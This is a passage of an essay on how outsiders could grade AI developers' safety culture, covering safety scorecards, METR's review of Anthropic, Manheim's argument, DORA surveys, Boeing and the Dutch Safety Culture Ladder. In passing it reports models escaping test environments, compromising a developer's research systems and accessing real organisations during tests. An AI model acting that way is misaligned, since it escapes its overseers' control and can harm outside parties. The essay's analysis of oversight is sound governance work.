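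METR's review suggests two different rungs. Anthropic let an outside organisation see unflattering evidence and publish a critical verdict, which is how a company near the top of the ladder would behave. But METR's verdict makes the report look calculative, because the report contained plenty of analysis and its reassuring conclusion depended mostly on something other than the company's precautions.

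METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for anyone grading developers from published material, because what a company withholds could change its grade.

### What outside scorecards measure

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of academics and governance experts graded eight companies on areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ or a C overall. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or D-. No company, including those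 with a C+ overall, scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

The panel used public material and answers to a survey, which five of the eight companies returned. The index therefore partly measures disclosure, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Outsiders can learn from the published policy what protection the company promises, but not whether employees trust the policy enough to use it.

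SaferAI, a French non-profit, also uses public material to rate how developers manage risk, including how they identify risks, reduce them and assign responsibility for them. These are mostly the systems a company builds to reach the calculative rung. A high rating would therefore be good evidence that a developer has these systems on paper, but much weaker evidence that it has climbed any further.

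Published policies can show that a procedure exists, but they seldom show whether anybody uses it or whether it is any good, which Hudson also asks. Some documents exist largely because of the law. For example, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with new rules in California and the European Union. Even a pathological company would produce such a document if the law required one. The incidents reveal more than the policies because they show what happened when a company needed its procedures.

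Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company says that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce have begun to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The protocols include discussions with employees, who could say whether they use the procedures. But the assessors are there to study models and safeguards, so culture will come up only in passing unless somebody asks about it.

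### Developers with too little evidence to grade

The record is much thinner for other developers. Google DeepMind scored close to OpenAI and Anthropic on the index, but Brundage and colleagues note that the company often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors. That could reflect a habit of secrecy or ordinary confidentiality agreements.

Meta was the only American company that did not answer the index's survey. Its managers may dislike scrutiny, or they may just have seen no reason to help a campaign group grade them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that both Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during tests. Meta's disclosure counts against the first explanation, but one disclosure and one unanswered survey are not enough to place the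 company on a rung.

xAI did answer the survey, and its low grade is a reason for concern about its safety practices. It says little about whether xAI's staff can bring bad news to their managers, or what the managers do with it.

The three Chinese developers also have low grades, and only one of them returned the survey. Brundage and colleagues describe China as the most notable example of a country that builds many advanced models but lags on independent assessment. Few outsiders can therefore observe how these companies work. An assessor who treated their silence as concealment would put them on the pathological rung, but that placement might only reflect how willing they are to answer an American non-profit.

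## Whether the ladder and self-assessment transfer to AI

An accident on an oil platform can kill the people who work there, but the people an AI model might harm are mostly outside the office where it is trained. The ladder's rungs could therefore describe AI developers poorly. Even if the rungs fit, the quality of a grade will depend on the people who award it.

### Manheim's argument

In 2023 the policy researcher David Manheim argued that AI developers need a safety culture but lack several of the conditions that helped other industries build theirs. He thinks most other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but if people don't care, these measures turn into box-ticking or companies cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests.

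A safety culture usually needs agreement about the risks. Oil workers agree that gas can explode, but AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the framing of AI as an existential risk and argue that this framing draws attention away from how real systems cause harm. An assessor therefore has to decide which problems count before judging whether a developer looks for them in advance.

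Manheim also argues that people pay more attention to a danger if they encounter it often or if it could hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or would affect somebody else. Safety cultures also usually grow around routines for present hazards, such as checklists and exercises, and it is hard to write a checklist for a danger that nobody has encountered.

AI developers also took their habits from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups that want to move fast. Such habits are hard to change. Manheim adds that these companies do not put safety before profit or hire enough people who care about it. But he sees some promise in risk analysis, red-teaming (attacking your own system to find its weaknesses) and audits, which could at least make a lack of safety common knowledge.

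The argument's point about routines is weaker now, because models that escape from test environments are already a hazard, and staff can rehearse an emergency stop or test the containment every day. Developers are also more exposed to harm from their own models than they were, since OpenAI's models have compromised some of the company's research systems. The commercial pressure and the disagreement about risks remain.

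Manheim is also rather generous to the older industries. The crew at Macondo were exposed to the danger, knew what a blowout was and had plenty of routines. His conditions probably make it easier to reach the upper rungs but do not guarantee it. A developer that lacks them may be stuck low on the ladder, but the ladder could still describe it correctly.

### Rare disasters, immature methods and AI agents

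Hudson's definitions of the rungs raise three more doubts about whether the ladder fits AI developers. These doubts are inferences, because nobody appears to have studied them in AI companies.

To check whether grades track safety, researchers need outcomes to compare them with. Oil companies at least count injuries, but injuries to an AI developer's staff would be almost no evidence about its models, and catastrophes are too rare to compare. Suppose four developers on the upper rungs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and four on the lower rungs each have a 2% chance. The chance that none of the eight causes one in ten years is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.98⁴⁰, or about 30%. If exactly one does, there is about a one-in-three chance that it is on the upper rungs.

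Smaller events, such as failures of containment, would give researchers more data. But a developer that monitors its models closely will find more of them, so a high count could reflect close monitoring or frequent failures. It would be more informative to compare how many known incidents the developer found itself with how many it first heard about from outsiders.

The calculative rung raises a different problem, because AI developers do not yet have settled methods for measuring many of their risks. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". A company can still assign responsibilities, log incidents and rehearse emergency stops, so a calculative stage is possible. But Hudson also asks whether a system is any good,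 and nobody could yet answer that question for many risk assessments.

This could also disrupt the order of the rungs, which puts systems before the search for unknown problems. In a young field, researchers may have to find problems before anyone can write sensible procedures for them. A developer with excellent red-teaming and poor paperwork would then look both proactive and reactive, even though it hadn't done things in the wrong order.

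The last doubt concerns the workforce, whose involvement distinguishes the top two rungs, because AI agents now do some of the work. An assessor could ask an agent the workshop's questions, but its answers would be a particularly weak form of self-assessment because the company being assessed trained it. Agents are also part of the hazard, which is not normally true of a drilling crew.

It makes more sense to keep "workforce" for people and treat the agents as equipment that people have to supervise. An assessor can then ask whether the supervisors understand what the agents are doing and have time to check it. Kroll and colleagues warn that companies often put a person "in the loop" who lacks the information or control to prevent a failure and takes the blame afterwards. Blaming that person would be typical of the reactive rung. One advantage of agents is that they can leave detailed logs,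 which an assessor could use to check how often an agent flagged a problem and whether anybody responded.

### How information travels

These doubts hardly affect the part of the ladder that comes from Westrum. Managers can punish, tolerate or train messengers in any organisation, including one where nobody can get hurt. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. In response, the bank changed the assumptions of its risk model. About two and a half years later it sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run and collapsed. They also report that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". These cases show that the problem exists outside physically dangerous industries such as oil drilling. Kroll and colleagues picked them because things went wrong, however,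 so the cases can't show how often bad news gets lost in companies that do well.

Software companies already use Westrum's types. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* gives six statements for measuring culture, for example that people actively seek information and that messengers are not punished for bringing bad news. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is the score. DORA describes the measure as highly valid and reliable.

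DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023*, which surveyed nearly 3,000 people, found that teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance, a measure covering customers, profits and market share. It also linked generative culture to operational performance, which covers how often a service is slow, wrong or unavailable. Operational performance is closer to safety, but the failures it covers are far less severe than a catastrophe.

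The survey's design limits what can be concluded from the 30% figure. DORA recruited people through social media, email and word of mouth, and added a paid-for or otherwise targeted panel. The data are not experimental, although the researchers tried to adjust for other factors. The same people rated both culture and performance, so somebody who likes their employer may have scored both too high. The report says that culture "drives" performance, but on its download page DORA (2023) writes more cautiously that the two "correlate".

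Because the score is an average of six answers, a team that punishes messengers can still look more generative than most, which would matter a lot at an AI developer. Suppose a respondent strongly agrees with five of the statements but strongly disagrees that messengers go unpunished. The average is (7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 1) / 6 = 6. On the 0 to 10 scale in DORA's report, this is about 8.3, above the 2023 median of 7.8. Five of the six statements are also about "my team", and a safety team may be open with its own members while executives ignore it.

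DORA's work is good evidence that software staff can answer Westrum's questions, but it isn't evidence that their answers predict whether a company will have a serious accident.

### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues argue that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power, and that nobody can add parts of it and expect a predictable fall in risk. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system. Their warning applies to Hudson's ladder because it comes with a programme for climbing it, which may encourage companies to treat culture as something they can install.

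Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Appointing an official critic has the same weakness. Experiments on team decisions have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role.

An assessor of an AI developer should look at authority as well as attitudes, because staff may feel free to object to a release and still have no power to stop it. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the ways that old failures recur in AI. They argue mostly from past disasters and do not measure how common such reviews are at AI developers. An assessor could check this at a particular company by asking who can stop a release, when they last did so and what happened to them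 afterwards.

### Boeing's delegated certification

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company's own employees supply the judgments that outsiders rely on. The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued that the subsystem had worked on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that the company did not tell pilots about.

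Congressional investigators later reported that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal survey at Boeing perceived undue pressure. The result shows that staff were willing to report a problem when their employer asked, though not that pressure caused the flaw in the aircraft. The self-assessment detected the pressure about two years before the first crash, so the weak point was Boeing's response. An AI developer could run an equally honest survey and then do nothing about the results, and outsiders wouldn't know.

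Boeing's employees were certifying an aircraft, but they had the same conflict of interest as managers who grade their own company's culture, because a bad result would have cost their employer money. AI developers race each other to release models, so their staff may well feel similar pressure.

### The Dutch certificate

In the Netherlands, companies can have an outside auditor place them on a version of the ladder. ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, developed the scheme with rail contractors, engineering firms, consultants and academics, according to the *Handboek Safety Culture Ladder* (2023) from NEN, the Dutch standards institute. NEN's *An honest conversation is the basis for an audit* reports that more than 2,000 companies use the scheme.

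NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder certification scheme* (2023) keeps Hudson's five levels but calls the top one "progressive". Auditors look at five themes: leadership, skills, work processes, co-operation with outside parties, and learning. For each, they consider the preconditions for safe work and how people behave. The scheme's definition of "employee" includes temporary and self-employed workers, which would be useful at an AI developer that relies on contractors.

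Before the audit interviews, the company often fills in a questionnaire about itself. Two auditors from an independent certification body then interview staff and watch them work, according to NEN's *Step-by-step plan*. In NEN's *You can't just change culture over a Friday afternoon drink*, an auditor describes doing extra random interviews when the workplace does not match what people said earlier. BG BAU (2020), the accident insurer for the German construction industry, says the audits take place every year. A company that wants a higher rung has to wait at least six months, according to the certifier Kiwa's *Safety Culture Ladder*.

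This is much better than asking managers to grade themselves, but the number of interviews matters. Witteveen+Bos' *Certification Safety Culture Ladder extended* (2020) reports that 42 of the engineering consultancy's staff were audited for a certificate on the third rung. Suppose auditors picked 42 people at random from an AI developer with 5,000 employees, 100 of whom worked in a team where people were afraid to report problems. The chance of missing that team would be 0.98⁴², or about 43%. Auditors of an AI developer should therefore deliberately choose people from the teams that train, test and secure its models.

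NEN designed the scheme for every type of organisation, so an AI developer could presumably apply for a certificate now. The scheme's definition of health and safety covers users and third parties, and cybersecurity where relevant, but it also includes stress and well-being at work. An auditor who knew little about AI might assess stress and well-being carefully and never ask how the company contains its models.

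The scheme ultimately aims to reduce incidents. It is hard to find evidence that certified companies have had fewer incidents than similar uncertified companies. Independent auditors make a company less likely to overrate itself, but they can't make up for the ladder's lack of validation.

### What a credible grade would require

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to the audit, not the company, so a thorough audit of a company with a terrible culture could still reach a high level. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company.

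The first level matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and in January 2026 they considered the top two not yet feasible. The second level involves more private information and a broader look at risks across the company. A grade for culture would probably need at least this level, because a test of one model cannot show how managers treat bad news.

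The EU's code goes some way towards this. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples of what would indicate one:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
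- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
- The company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

These are sensible questions, and they fit Westrum's ideas. But they are only examples, the company runs the surveys, and the code does not require it to publish the results. The code does not provide a grade either. Its provisions on incidents are stricter. A signatory has to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and about a death within ten. Its reports also have to include any related patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses. In time, the AI Office could have the outcome data that researchers would need to check a grade, although outsiders might not see it.

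Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff and to records of how a company makes decisions. The public record of AI developers suggests more specifically what an assessor of culture would need:

| Access | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Confidential interviews with people the auditor chooses, including contractors and recent leavers | Whether staff expect punishment for bringing bad news |
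| All internal records of incidents and near misses, with dates | Whether managers hid an incident or learned of it late |
| Records of decisions on training and releases, including objections | Whether an objection has ever changed a decision |
| Logs of alerts and of the response to each | Whether anybody acts on what the monitoring finds |

Companies could reasonably worry about leaks of security details and trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The interviews also need to stay confidential, especially from the employees' managers. Auditors could publish a grade for each dimension and keep the evidence private.

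A certificate can also make box-ticking worse. NEN presents its ladder as suitable for choosing suppliers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. Tying contracts to audits would give companies a reason to prepare for the audit instead of improving their safety. Outside certifiers can fail too. The Dutch transport and environment inspectorate, ILT, examined 40 other certification schemes and found too little co-operation, information-sharing and supervision, so it questioned whether their certificates were sound.

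To reduce this danger, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, disclose their financial ties and answer to a body that audits them. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. NEN gives its casebook of good auditing practice only to certifiers, which may make it harder for companies to rehearse the right answers. These measures would help, but box-ticking is likely to be worst in the companies that care least about safety, the ones outsiders most need to identify. At those companies, an auditor should give more weight to old incident records than to interviews, because managers can coach their staff before a visit but cannot easily alter records from a year ago.
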